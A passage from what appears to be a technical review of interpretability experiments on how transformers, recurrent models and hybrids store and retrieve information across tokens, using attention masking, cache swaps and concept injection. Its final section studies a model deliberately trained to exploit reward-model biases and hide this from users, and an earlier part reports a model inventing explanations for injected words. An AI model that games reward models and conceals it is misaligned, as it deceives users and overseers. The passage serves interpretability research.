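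"Lightning" was nowhere in the text, so the model must have used activations computed at earlier positions. This shows that a model can use stored information that was never written down, which the number-guessing games could not establish. But the experimenters stored that information, so the result doesn't show that a model stores its own unspoken choices in this way. It also leaves open whether the model's report drew directly on activations at the user's message or on a copy made in between. Separating these possibilities requires blocking or editing access to particular earlier positions.

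### Present in another format

An empty readout is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right column, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions in the same passage. Swapping them changed the model's answer but had no effect on where it broke the lines.

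The paper summarises a related finding by Bogdan and Lindsey, who found that a model represents the same name or trait in one format while the text is discussing the person or thing it belongs to, and in a different format once the text has moved on. The model can use only the first format to answer explicit questions about the information.

Decoding a fact at a late position doesn't establish that a later answer relies on the fact as stored there. Suppose a story introduces Anna, a doctor, and then turns to Ben. A probe might still find "doctor" in the activations at Ben's sentences, in the format for earlier entities. According to Bogdan and Lindsey's result, the model can't use that copy to answer a direct question about Anna's profession. It would presumably have to go back to the sentences about Anna.

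### Summaries of the past

Some researchers have looked for a running summary of everything in the context instead of a single concept. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. Such a model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can still work out how probable each hidden state is. If b is the list of these probabilities, and T for a token x contains the chance of each move together with the emission of x, the observer's update is

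$$b_t = \frac{b_{t-1}\, T^{(x_t)}}{b_{t-1}\, T^{(x_t)}\, \mathbf{1}}$$

where the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Shai and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover these probabilities from the residual stream.

Since the formula computes each belief from the previous one, it is easy to conclude that the transformer does the same and passes its belief from token to token. But substituting each step into the next gives

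$$b_t \propto b_0\, T^{(x_1)}\, T^{(x_2)} \cdots T^{(x_t)}$$

which depends only on the starting belief and the tokens. A transformer can combine these factors in pairs, as it can with the flips of the light switch, so the probe would succeed even if no belief passed from one token to the next.

Narrowing the residual stream need not make a transformer forget, because the earlier tokens remain in the context. A narrow stream limits how much one position can represent, but if the summary at that position omits a detail that matters 20 tokens later, the model can attend to the earlier tokens and derive it again. A recurrent network with an equally narrow state would lose the detail.

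## Experiments that block or edit access to earlier positions

To find out whether the "orange" in the readout at "wall" came from the instruction or from "ook", an experimenter has to change the information available at a position. They can block attention between chosen positions, replace stored keys and values with those from another run, or add a concept to the activations at an earlier position and look for its effects at later ones.

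### Blocking attention

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced a method called attention knockout. They wanted to know how a model completes sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". To stop position r from reading position c, they add minus infinity to the attention score between the two before the softmax:

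$$s_{r,c} = \frac{q_r \cdot k_c}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{r,c}, \qquad M_{r,c} = -\infty$$

The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so position c gets no weight, and the softmax divides the weight among the remaining positions. Transformers use the same method to prevent attention to later positions. Geva and colleagues applied it to all heads in a band of neighbouring layers (9 of 48 in GPT-2 and 5 of 28 in GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model) and measured how much the probability of the model's answer fell.

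The experiment used about 1,200 sentences per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by Apple", all of which the model completed correctly. When the last position could not read the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other words ("is owned by") in earlier layers reduced it by 35 to 45 per cent. At the last token of the subject, close to half of the top 50 words decoded from the upper layers were related to the subject, although the sentence contained none of this information. So the model works out facts about Beats Music at that position, and the last position uses them a few tokens later. This comes close to direct retrieval of something the model computed but never wrote. However, the weights of the attention heads often contain the link from subject to answer, so "Apple" may not have been stored there.

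A knockout cuts only the direct connection, and only in the chosen layers. Information about Beats Music could still reach the last position through "owned", or could have moved before the blocked layers. Geva and colleagues acknowledge such leakage between positions in earlier layers. A large drop is therefore good evidence for a direct route, but a small drop is weak evidence against one.

The details also differ between model families. In GPT-2, the early feed-forward layers supplied most of the information about the subject. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocks the whole output of an attention or feed-forward module instead of single connections, and finds that the early attention layers contribute more in Qwen-based models. This is a reason not to generalise from GPT-2. However, blocking a whole attention module cuts off all earlier positions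 at once, so the experiment can't identify which connections carry the information.

### Replacing cached keys and values

Masking removes information, but an answer can get worse for many reasons. Replacing information gives a more specific prediction, that the answer should change to one particular alternative. The experimenter runs the model on one text and saves its keys and values, then runs it on a second text with the same number of tokens and overwrites some of the second run's keys and values with the saved ones before the model answers.

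Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, exchanged the key and value entries for entire prompts between pairs with a similar structure but different answers. When they exchanged only the values, the models gave the other prompt's answer in 50 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When they exchanged only the keys, the models did not switch to the other prompt's answer, but they gave the original prompt's correct answer only about 30 to 40 per cent of the time. This fits the separate roles of keys and values in attention.

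Replacing both the keys and the values with those from the other prompt produced that prompt's answer every time. This was almost guaranteed, because the last position gets information about the rest of the prompt only through attention. Replacing every key and value left only the last token itself from the original text.

Replacing the entries at only some positions is more informative, because it can produce a cache that no text would produce. In an ordinary run, even if an answer seems to depend on something stored at "ook", the model may have derived it again from the instruction. Suppose an experimenter runs the model with the instruction to think of apples, saves the entries for the copied sentence, and inserts them into a run with the instruction to think of oranges. The copied words are the same in both runs, so the first layer's keys and values at those positions are the same too.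 The inserted entries differ from the ones they replace only in what the higher layers computed from the instruction. If the model then answers "apples", it must have used this stored content, because the second run's text doesn't mention apples.

### Adding a concept at an earlier position

An experimenter can also put content that is not in the text into the cache by adding a concept vector to the activations, as in the "lightning" experiment. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added such a vector to layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer Qwen model while it processed the first turn of a conversation, whose text was the same in every trial. They then removed the vector, kept the cache, and asked in the second turn whether someone had injected a concept. Since the vector was no longer being added when the model processed the question, it could affect the answer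 only through the cache.

The injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent with a bare question. It raised the probability from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent when the prompt also contained the abstract of an earlier introspection paper and a document explaining how cached information reaches later positions. A readout of the intermediate layers showed "yes" approaching 100 per cent around layers 58 to 62, then falling sharply in the last two or three layers. So a model's denial that it notices anything is weak evidence that later positions can't read the stored content.

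The injection might make "yes" more likely whatever the question. It hardly changed the answers to easy factual questions, but it shifted the answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several conditions, it shifted these answers more than the answer to the question about injection. The concept identification test is better evidence that the model's answers reflected the specific content injected. With the most favourable of 24 prompts and a list of nine concepts, the model identified "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time when it was injected and "death" 89 per cent of the time, but it never identified "cats" or "bread". The effect of the document also varied between models. In Llama 3.3 70B, it reduced detection accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent.

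*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably name the injected concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". A model that correctly reports an injection may therefore not have retrieved the injected concept. Picking from nine options is easier than naming a concept freely, which may explain part of the difference between the two papers' results.

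Jack Lindsey used injection to test whether a model uses its earlier computations when it judges its own words. In the experiment, first published in 2025 and described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt asks Claude Opus 4.1 which word comes to mind when it reads a certain sentence. The experimenter fills in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, then asks whether the model meant to say it or said it by accident. Normally the model calls it an accident. When Lindsey added the concept vector for "bread" to the activations at the sentence, before the reply, the model in successful cases claimed that it had meant to say "bread" and invented an explanation of why the word had come to mind.

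Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words. Injecting the matching concept made the model disown the word significantly less often, but only when the injection was in a range of layers slightly past the middle of the network. Lindsey also injected the concept of an unrelated word, to check that the effect didn't come from the mere presence of an injection. Injecting the right concept at the follow-up question, after the reply, had no similar effect. The effect was largest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, but abilities of this kind are unreliable even in these models. In a related test, which asked Opus 4.1 directly whether it detected an injected thought, the detection rate was 18 per cent over 50 trials with one version of the prompt.

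Lindsey considers two ways a model could judge whether it meant a word, and notes that there are possibilities in between. The model could work out from the text what it would have said, or it could consult the prediction it computed before the reply. The text was the same with and without the injection, so the words alone can't explain the change in the model's judgement. But the injection also altered the stored representation of the sentence, which may have made "bread" look like a natural response. The model could then have used the altered representation to estimate afresh how likely "bread" was, without retrieving a stored prediction. The experiment also doesn't show where the model got the information it used to answer the follow-up question. It could have come from the sentence itself or from a later position, such as the one just before the reply, where a model would normally predict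 its next word.

### Preparing for later tokens

An answer may use content from an earlier position even if the model didn't compute it there for later use. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two explanations for why earlier positions contain useful content. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because it will help at later ones, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and this also happens to be useful later.

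They tested this by changing how models learn. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error, ℓ, at every position. If θ with the index i stands for the weights as used at position i, the gradient (the direction of adjustment) is a sum over pairs of positions:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with j greater than i reward a computation at position i for reducing the error at the later position j. Wu and colleagues omit these terms in a method they call myopic training. Later positions can still read everything at earlier positions, but training no longer shapes the earlier computations to reduce error at later positions. The difference in error between a myopic model and a normal one measures how much pre-caching contributes.

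Pre-caching was essential in an artificial task. The model reads a series of random numbers and usually only has to repeat the current one. With probability p, the correct output is instead a sum over the ten preceding numbers:

$$y_n = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\, x_{n-i})$$

A two-layer transformer can compute one sine at each position and add them up later, which is much easier than computing all ten at the end. With p at 0.01, there is a 90 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰) that a given sine will never be needed. The normally trained model computed the sines anyway. Its error, scaled by p, was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. So training can lead a model to compute things at one position that are useful only at later positions, even when they are rarely needed there.

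The effect was small in ordinary text. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 had an error of 3.28 after normal training, 3.40 after myopic training, and 5.33 when trained without access to earlier positions. The myopic model therefore kept (5.33 − 3.40) / (5.33 − 3.28), or 94 per cent, of the benefit of looking back, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. Pre-caching became more important as model size increased, up to the largest model tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. Current models are far larger, so pre-caching may matter more in them than it did in GPT-2. The training texts were also only 64 tokens long, which left little room to prepare far ahead.

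*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that how far ahead models compute depends on the task. Their activations contained information mainly about the next few tokens in text generated from a formal grammar, but much more about distant tokens in a task that models can solve by working backwards.

These results bear on the oranges example because representing "orange" at the token "ook" doesn't help the model predict "edly". If later answers do depend on that representation, training may have encouraged the model to store such content there for later use, or the representation may be a useful by-product of attending to the instruction. Wu and colleagues show that training can encourage this kind of storage, but that small models do little of it in ordinary text.

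### A test for the oranges

The methods above can be combined to test how the model arrives at "oranges". Suppose the instruction to think of oranges takes up positions 1 to 10, the copied sentence takes up positions 11 to 40, and position 41 holds the question about what the model was thinking of. A real question is several tokens long, and any mask on position 41 would have to apply to all of those tokens and to the reply. The software supplies the tokens of the copied sentence, so the text is identical in every condition.

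The table gives the answer each hypothesis predicts. The trained disposition here is a tendency to say "oranges" whatever the instruction was. "Guess" means the model does no better than it would without an instruction.

| Intervention | Direct retrieval | Relay | Trained disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | oranges | oranges | oranges |
| (a) 41 cannot see 1–10 | guess | oranges | oranges |
| (b) 41 cannot see 11–40 | oranges | guess | oranges |
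| (c) 11–40 cannot see 1–10 | oranges | guess | oranges |
| (d) The cache at 11–40 comes from a run about apples | oranges | apples | oranges |
| (e) Every position sees only the 8 before it | guess | oranges | oranges |
| (f) The cache at 1–10 comes from a run about apples | apples | oranges | oranges |

No single row separates all three hypotheses. Blocking attention from the question to the instruction (a) or shortening the attention window at every position (e) distinguishes direct retrieval from relay and disposition, which predict the same answer. Blocking attention from the question to the copied sentence (b) or from the copied sentence to the instruction (c), or inserting the apple entries into the copied sentence (d), distinguishes relay from direct retrieval and disposition, which predict the same answer in those cases.

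The best combination of experiments is the two cache replacements. If the answer changes to "apples" when the copied sentence comes from the apple run, but not when the instruction does, the model is reading a copy. The reverse pattern means it is reading the instruction. If the answer is "oranges" both times, a disposition is the likely explanation. Running the model on an ordinary instruction to think of apples would check this. With either replacement, the predicted wrong answer is specifically "apples", which general damage to the model is unlikely to produce.

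An answer of "apples" in (d) would not show that content is relayed from word to word. Each position in the apple run may have attended directly to the instruction, and the question may then have retrieved the content from one of those positions. To test for a relay, the experimenter could insert the apple entries only at positions 11 to 25, let the model recompute positions 26 to 40, and then read the activations at position 40. These should still show "orange" if that position retrieves content directly from the instruction, but "apple" if the content is relayed. The readouts are less useful in (c), because "orange" should disappear from the activations over the copied sentence under both direct retrieval and relay. If "orange" remains there, that points to a disposition.

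With a window of 8 positions (e), information needs at least four hops to get from position 10 to position 41, for instance through positions 18, 26 and 34. A 32-layer model has more than enough layers for this. But a relay that normally uses longer hops would also fail in (e), so a wrong answer there would not rule out relay in the unmodified model.

Earlier experiments used parts of this design. Geva and colleagues blocked the last position's access to chosen words, and Dinh and colleagues swapped the cache for whole prompts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues changed activations at earlier positions and questioned the model later, as did Lindsey. None of them tested whether a model carries a thought through an unrelated sentence. The combined design is a proposal, and the entries in the table are predictions.

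### Problems with masks and replacements

A mask puts the model in a situation that never occurred in training. In the earlier example with attention scores of 4, 1 and 1, "oranges" got about 91 per cent of the weight. Blocking it raises "painting" and "hung" from about 4.5 to 50 per cent each, so the position also receives much more irrelevant content, and the model may fail for reasons unrelated to the loss of "oranges". Trained transformers also often put a large share of their attention on the first token, whatever it is, and a mask on positions 1 to 10 would block that token too. To avoid this, the experimenter can put neutral text before the instruction and leave it visible. They should also block the same number of irrelevant positions for comparison, and ask a control question whose answer doesn't depend on anything behind the mask. If the model can't answer the control question either,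 its failure on the original question is weak evidence about the route.

Redundant storage is a more serious problem because it can look like a trained disposition. Suppose the model can get "oranges" equally well from the instruction and from the copied sentence. It will then answer "oranges" in (a), (b) and (c), just as a model with a disposition would. Blocking both routes at once solves this, because only a disposition could then still produce "oranges". It also helps to record the difference δ between the log probabilities of "oranges" and "apples", as Zhang and colleagues did for "yes" and "no", instead of only the model's answer. If δ falls from 6 to 5.5 when either route is blocked, but to 0 when both are, the model could use either route when the other was blocked. Redundancy also complicates the replacements, since the question would receive "oranges" from one place and "apples"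 from the other, and δ would probably fall somewhere in between.

Other parts of the network may compensate in a similar way. If a head in layer 15 can't read the instruction, a head in layer 20 may read it instead, so a mask on layers 13 to 17 would seem to have little effect. The experimenter should therefore start by masking all layers and narrow the mask only if that changes the answer. The model may also use some unblocked routes only when its normal one fails, which limits what (a) can show. An answer of "oranges" in (a) means that the copied sentence contains enough information to answer the question, but the intact model may never use that sentence. The replacement in (d) handles this better because the instruction stays readable, so the model doesn't need a substitute route.

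Even if the model never sees the instruction, it may say "oranges" because it is a common fruit to name. To measure how much of the result is guesswork, researchers could repeat the test with many words, including unlikely ones such as "quinces", and compare how often the model says each word with how often it does so when the prompt contains no instruction.

The last difficulty is that masking at test time doesn't test the same thing as masking during training. Wu and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-2 from scratch to read keys and values from another, frozen model. Its error was 3.26, slightly below the frozen model's 3.28, so a network can learn to work well with a cache that it didn't produce. A network given such a cache only at test time has had no chance to adapt. Similarly, a model trained with a window of 8 positions would have to learn relay to answer the question about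 oranges. Its success would show that transformers can learn relay, but not that a model with full access uses it.

For the ordinary model, the experimenter could shrink the window in small steps at test time. Position 41 can attend to some of the instruction only if the window is at least 31 positions long. If the model starts to answer incorrectly as soon as the window is shorter than that, but can still answer control questions about nearby text, direct retrieval is the better explanation. If the answer stays correct down to a window of 10 or 15, and the model does no better than guessing when the instruction is removed, the copied positions must be able to pass the content on.

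## Comparison with models that carry a recurrent state

Recurrent models are useful controls because they can't look back. If one of them names oranges long after the instruction, either the information survived in its state or the answer came from a trained disposition. The simplest kind computes its hidden state as

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$$

Here x is the encoding of the current token, W, U and b are learned, and tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. The vector h has the same length at every step, so each new token changes numbers that may already encode something else. An LSTM adds gates, which control how much of the old state to keep and how much new input to write.

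*Priming* (2026) calls storage of this fixed size "fading", and the exact but growing storage of an attention layer "eidetic".

### Recall of word lists

Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022), in *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, compared an LSTM with transformers of the time. They gave the models short stories in which Mary writes down a list of nouns, takes a break and reads the list again. For each noun, they computed the surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. They expressed the second list's average surprisal as a percentage of the first list's, so 100 per cent means no sign of recall.

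GPT-2 read a list of ten unrelated nouns, some intervening text, and then a second list. When the second list repeated the first exactly, GPT-2's surprisal fell to 2 per cent of its level on the first list. It fell to 58 per cent when the same nouns came in a different order, and to 96 per cent when the nouns were new. GPT-2 had therefore recovered both the words and their order. Lengthening the text between the lists from 26 to 435 tokens made little difference.

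The LSTM retained much less. With 26 tokens between the lists, its surprisal fell by about 5 per cent, and only when both lists came from the same category, such as birds. The order of the nouns made no difference. Even with only four tokens between the lists, surprisal for three or five unrelated nouns fell by 4 or 5 per cent. Armeni and colleagues conclude that the LSTM retained the gist of the list, weighted towards its first items.

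However, the comparison with GPT-2 exaggerates the effect of the architecture, because GPT-2 was trained on about 8 million web documents and the LSTM on the smaller Wikitext-103 collection. When the researchers trained a transformer with GPT-2's design on Wikitext-103, its surprisal was 88 per cent for repeated lists and 92 per cent for reordered ones. This transformer added 2 × 12 × 768 = 18,432 numbers to its cache for every token and still recalled the list only weakly. A transformer with random weights showed no recall. Access to every earlier token makes precise recall possible only if the model has learned to use it.

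A recurrent state can also hold precise information. Gong's LSTM, trained on the N-back task, solved it at every N tested with a state of 512 numbers. The 2022 LSTM's memory may therefore be gist-like partly because gist helps predict ordinary text, and partly because its state is limited in size.

### Copying and the size of the state

The size of the state does set a hard limit on copying. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, derive it by counting. Suppose a model reads a random string of L letters from an alphabet of D letters, and then has to reproduce it. There are D^L possible strings. If the model's state can take |S| different values, and the state alone determines the output, the model can reproduce at most |S| different strings. Hence

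$$P(\text{correct copy}) \le \frac{|S|}{D^L}$$

The limit on how much a recurrent state can hold matters only for long texts. A state of 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each holds 32,000 bits, enough to store about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A two-layer transformer can copy far longer strings by finding where the last few letters occurred before and producing the letter that came next.

Recurrent models also fail at lengths well within their capacity. Jelassi and colleagues trained models to copy strings of up to 50 letters and then tested them on longer ones. The accuracy of an LSTM and of Mamba dropped to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy declined much more gradually. Limited capacity is unlikely to explain this, because in another experiment the best recurrent models learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters, though they needed about 100 times as many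 examples as the transformers. Among models trained on ordinary text, Pythia transformers were much better than Mamba models of similar size at looking up numbers in a phone book given in the context, even though the Mamba models were better at predicting ordinary text.

*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) examines how much attention a recurrent model needs to match a transformer. A purely recurrent model reached only about 50 per cent coverage, a measure of how closely it matches the transformer it was distilled from. A model with 20 attention heads did much better than this even when its state dimension was reduced from 64 to 4, though its coverage fell below 90 per cent. This suggests that much of the larger state was used for retrieval.

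### A state that a model can search

Carrying information and retrieving it are not mutually exclusive. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, describe the state of a Mamba-2 layer, a newer version of Mamba, as a matrix M that each token updates and reads. In the notation used for attention, with a key k, a value v and a query q, the update and the output o are

$$M_t = a_t M_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = M_t^\top q_t$$

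Each token writes its value under its key, and a later token reads the state with its query. Expanding the recurrence gives

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} (a_{i+1} \cdots a_t)\,(q_t \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

so the output contains each earlier value in proportion to how well its key matches the query. This resembles attention without the softmax, except that older entries fade. If the decay factor a is 0.99 at every token, a value written 200 tokens earlier has 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13 per cent, of its original strength. Values whose keys are similar also get mixed together.

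A recurrent layer carries its state from token to token, but it can use that state as a store to search when it reaches a question. The presence of a recurrent state therefore doesn't show that a model keeps a thought active.

### Recurrence over depth and over tokens

Recurrent models differ in the state they carry. Mozer and colleagues classify recurrent transformers by whether the recurrence runs over depth, over steps, or both, and by how many input tokens the model processes per recurrent step.

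A looped transformer repeats the same layers, so its recurrence runs only over depth. Examples include the recurrent-depth model that Geiping and colleagues presented in 2025 and many successors. If such a model runs 8 layers four times, its residual stream passes through 32 layers of computation at each position. The result of each pass feeds the next pass at that position, but repetition by itself carries no state to the next token, which starts again from its own encoding.

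In Mamba and similar recurrent models, each layer passes its state to the same layer at the next token. Even so, Mamba is no more expressive than an ordinary transformer. DeltaNet, another recurrent model, is more expressive than a transformer when its update can reverse the sign of stored components.

Continuous-thought models combine both directions. COCONUT, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, feeds an internal vector back in as its next input several times before it processes another token. Such a vector can carry far more information than an emitted token, and none of that information appears in the text. Mozer and colleagues note that some models of this broad type can track a state and others can't.

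| Design | What it carries forward | Can it still look back? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Only the emitted token, outside the network | Yes, through the cache |
| Simple recurrent network or LSTM | A hidden state of fixed size | No |
| State-space model such as Mamba | A fixed-size state in each layer | No, it can only read its state |
| Looped-depth transformer | The residual stream, from pass to pass at one position | Yes |
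| Continuous-thought transformer | An internal vector, fed back as input | Yes |
| Hybrid of attention and recurrent layers | A fixed-size state in each recurrent layer | Yes, in its attention layers |

### Two stores in one model

The last two designs in the table have both a carried state and full attention, so the original difficulty returns. If a continuous-thought model solves more problems than an ordinary transformer, the vector it feeds back may hold intermediate results that the ordinary model would lose. But each additional step is also another pass through the layers, during which the model can attend to the question again. The improvement could come from this extra computation and rereading, even if the vector contained nothing specific to the problem.

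Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, give an example of a memory that a model has but does not use. They gave a transformer a written summary of a document and 128 trained memory slots whose keys and values encode the same document. After ordinary training with both, the model answered 24.1 per cent of questions correctly. Replacing the summary with one from an unrelated document lowered accuracy by 11.4 percentage points, whereas replacing the memory slots in the same way raised it by 2.4 points. The slots are not a recurrent state, but the experiment shows why researchers have to change the contents of an added memory to test whether the model uses it.

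### Resetting the state or removing the context

In a hybrid model, which has both an attention cache and a recurrent state, researchers can test each store separately. Suppose the model reads the instruction to think of oranges and the copied sentence. The experimenter saves the recurrent state and the cached keys and values, which count as part of the context here, then asks the question after resetting the state, removing the cache, or doing both. The experimenter has to save the state first because rerunning the model on a shortened text would produce a different state.

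| Where the information is | State reset, context kept | State kept, context removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the context | oranges | guess | guess |
| In the carried state | guess | oranges | guess |
| A full copy in each | oranges | oranges | guess |
| Part in each, both needed | guess | guess | guess |
| Trained disposition | oranges | oranges | oranges |

Removing both stores distinguishes a disposition from duplicate copies, as blocking both routes does in an ordinary transformer. If the model guesses in all three conditions, it may need both stores, or the interventions may have damaged it. Exchanging stores between two normal runs helps distinguish these two explanations, as replacing cache entries does in an ordinary transformer.

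The test shows which store carries information from the context to the question, but not which layers computed it. In a hybrid model, the cached keys and values may contain results from recurrent layers, and the recurrent state may contain results from attention layers.

### What hybrids keep in each store

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) ran both halves of this test in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. Their main models were Qwen3.5-4B, which alternates between attention and recurrent layers, and Falcon-H1-3B, which runs the two side by side. The success rates for Qwen3.5-4B were as follows.

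| Task | Both stores | Cache only | State only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the value stored under a key | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| Give the item at a position in a list | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Answer in the language the context requested | 97% | 1% | 70% |
| Answer in the style of a described persona | 69% | 14% | 49% |

Exact details thus came from the cache, while the language and style of the answer depended mostly on the recurrent state. With only the cache, the model could report an instruction that it didn't follow. When asked which language it should answer in, Qwen3.5-9B gave the language's English name ("German") 90 per cent of the time with only the cache, and the name in the requested language ("Deutsch") 95 per cent of the time with only the state.

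The state also kept something like the gist that the LSTM kept. After a list with words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", Qwen3.5-4B with only its state wrongly said that "sleep" had been in the list. It accepted such associated words 87 per cent of the time and unrelated absent words 10 per cent of the time. With only its cache, it accepted neither kind of word.

Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that removing either the cache or the state creates a combination that doesn't occur in normal use, so they took the cache from one context and the state from another. Each context had its own dictionary and language instruction. In at least 99 per cent of cases, both main models gave the value from the first context in the language of the second. Damage to the model could not easily produce this result. The cache and state have less distinct roles in some other models. Falcon-H1-34B gave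 the expected mixture only about 71 per cent of the time and kept to a persona better with the cache alone than with the state alone.

The experiment is also easy to get wrong. Much of the public code for hybrids uses a restored state only when the next input is a single token. If the experimenter feeds in the whole question at once, the software starts from an empty state without warning, and the model seems to have stored nothing in its state. To check for this, Afendulev and colleagues compared the model's output scores with a restored state and with an empty one. In one model the largest difference was exactly zero when they fed in the question all at once, and 12.1 when they fed it in token by token.

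### Use and capacity

Lee and colleagues ran the same two conditions on questions about long documents. To reset the state at the boundary between document and question, they changed the update rule to

$$S_t = g_t\,\mathcal{A}_t(S_{t-1}) + w_t$$

where 𝒜 is the normal transition and w is the new token's contribution. The switch g is 0 at the first token of the question, which erases the old state, and 1 at every other token. For the opposite condition, they blocked attention from the question to the document but left attention within the question intact.

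Qwen3.5-4B answered 30.2 per cent of questions correctly using both attention and its recurrent state, 20.2 per cent using attention only and 5.1 per cent using the recurrent state only. Fine-tuning on such questions raised accuracy to 34.6 per cent with both and 25.0 per cent with attention only, but accuracy with the recurrent state only was almost unchanged at 5.0 per cent.

The state could hold more than the low figure suggested. When Lee and colleagues added a second training objective, in which the model had to answer while attention to the document was blocked, accuracy with the state alone rose to 22.8 per cent, and accuracy with both stores to 38.5 per cent. A poor state-only result therefore reflects how a trained model uses its state and does not measure how much the state could hold.

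In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off attention in three hybrid models during answer generation. The models' ability to find a sentence hidden in a long text fell to zero, and the researchers concluded that retrieval depends exclusively on attention. But the intervention also prevented the models from attending to the question, so the result does not show that the recurrent state contributes nothing to retrieval. In a narrower test on RecurrentGemma-2B, the researchers blocked attention only to the hidden sentence during generation. Accuracy fell from 50.3 to 3.7 per cent, although the model could still attend to every other position. In that model, neither the recurrent state nor copies of the information at later positions could replace direct attention to the sentence.

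Kale and colleagues found a smaller contribution with a more sensitive method. In their stories, a ball belongs to Alice, Alice is in the garden and Bob is in the kitchen, and the model has to say where the ball is. Hybrids usually have some recurrent layers after their last attention layer. The researchers replaced the memory in those layers with the memory from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped places, leaving the text and the rest of the computation unchanged. In Nemotron-H, a hybrid from NVIDIA, this multiplied the odds of "kitchen" over "garden" by 2.7. Three other hybrids showed smaller effects, and three showed none.

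The model's first choice normally stayed the same, because attention had already put "garden" well ahead. When the researchers left out the last attention layer's contribution at the final token, the exchanged memory raised by 22 percentage points the share of stories in which Nemotron-H put "kitchen" first. Recurrent layers can therefore look up a particular fact in their state, even when that state alone isn't enough to answer the question. The architecture doesn't determine whether they do so, since one of the models with this ability was a smaller version of a model without it.

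### Keeping a transformer's summary but not its source

A standard transformer has no recurrent state to reset, but researchers can remove the source of some information while keeping later cache entries that may contain it. *MEMENTO* (2026) does this with models that write a short summary after each block of reasoning. Once the summary is complete, a mask hides the block from all later positions. The cache keeps the summary's keys and values, which the model computed while it could still attend to the block.

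The researchers tested whether these entries contain more than the summary's words by deleting the cache and recomputing it from the prompt and the summaries alone. The visible text was the same, but the new entries were computed without the hidden blocks. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 30 problems from a mathematics competition fell by 15 percentage points.

This is evidence that a transformer can use information it computed itself after that information is no longer in the visible text. In the "lightning" experiment, the experimenters had inserted the information. But a drop of 15 points amounts to only four or five problems, and the model had learned to work with summary entries computed while it could still attend to the block, so unfamiliar entries could account for part of the drop. A stricter test would keep the words of the summary but take its keys and values from a run with a different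 block, for example one where an intermediate result was 12 instead of 15. If the model then continued with 12, that number would have come from the stored entries.

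## What claims of persistence can rest on

A persistence claim is a claim that a model keeps the same state, such as a goal, an emotion or a plan, over a stretch of text. The evidence is usually that some representation recurs. The recurrence may come from direct retrieval, relay, a carried state or a trained disposition. Most of the claims below concern Claude models, which Anthropic's researchers discuss as standard transformers. If Claude models are standard transformers, they have no carried state, which leaves the other three sources.

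### Hidden objectives

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that scores answers by how much people would like them. Marks and colleagues taught a language model that reward models have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained it to exploit these biases and conceal this from users.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports Jacobian lens readings from the start of this model's replies. Some prompts were neutral ("What is 17 times 23?"), some touched on one of the biases ("Give me a recipe for banana bread"), and others asked the model about itself. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words for all three kinds of prompt, most often where a bias was relevant. In a baseline model without the hidden objective, neither word appeared on any prompt.

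The researchers describe this as "a standing representation of its hidden objective", but it is a trained disposition and does not show that the model keeps its objective in mind. Each prompt was a separate conversation, so nothing could have passed from the banana bread prompt to the multiplication prompt, and the words must come from the weights. To find out whether memory adds anything, an experimenter could compare the readout late in a long conversation with the readout for the same request in a new one. If "bias" is stronger after the model has added chocolate to three recipes, the earlier text contributes too.

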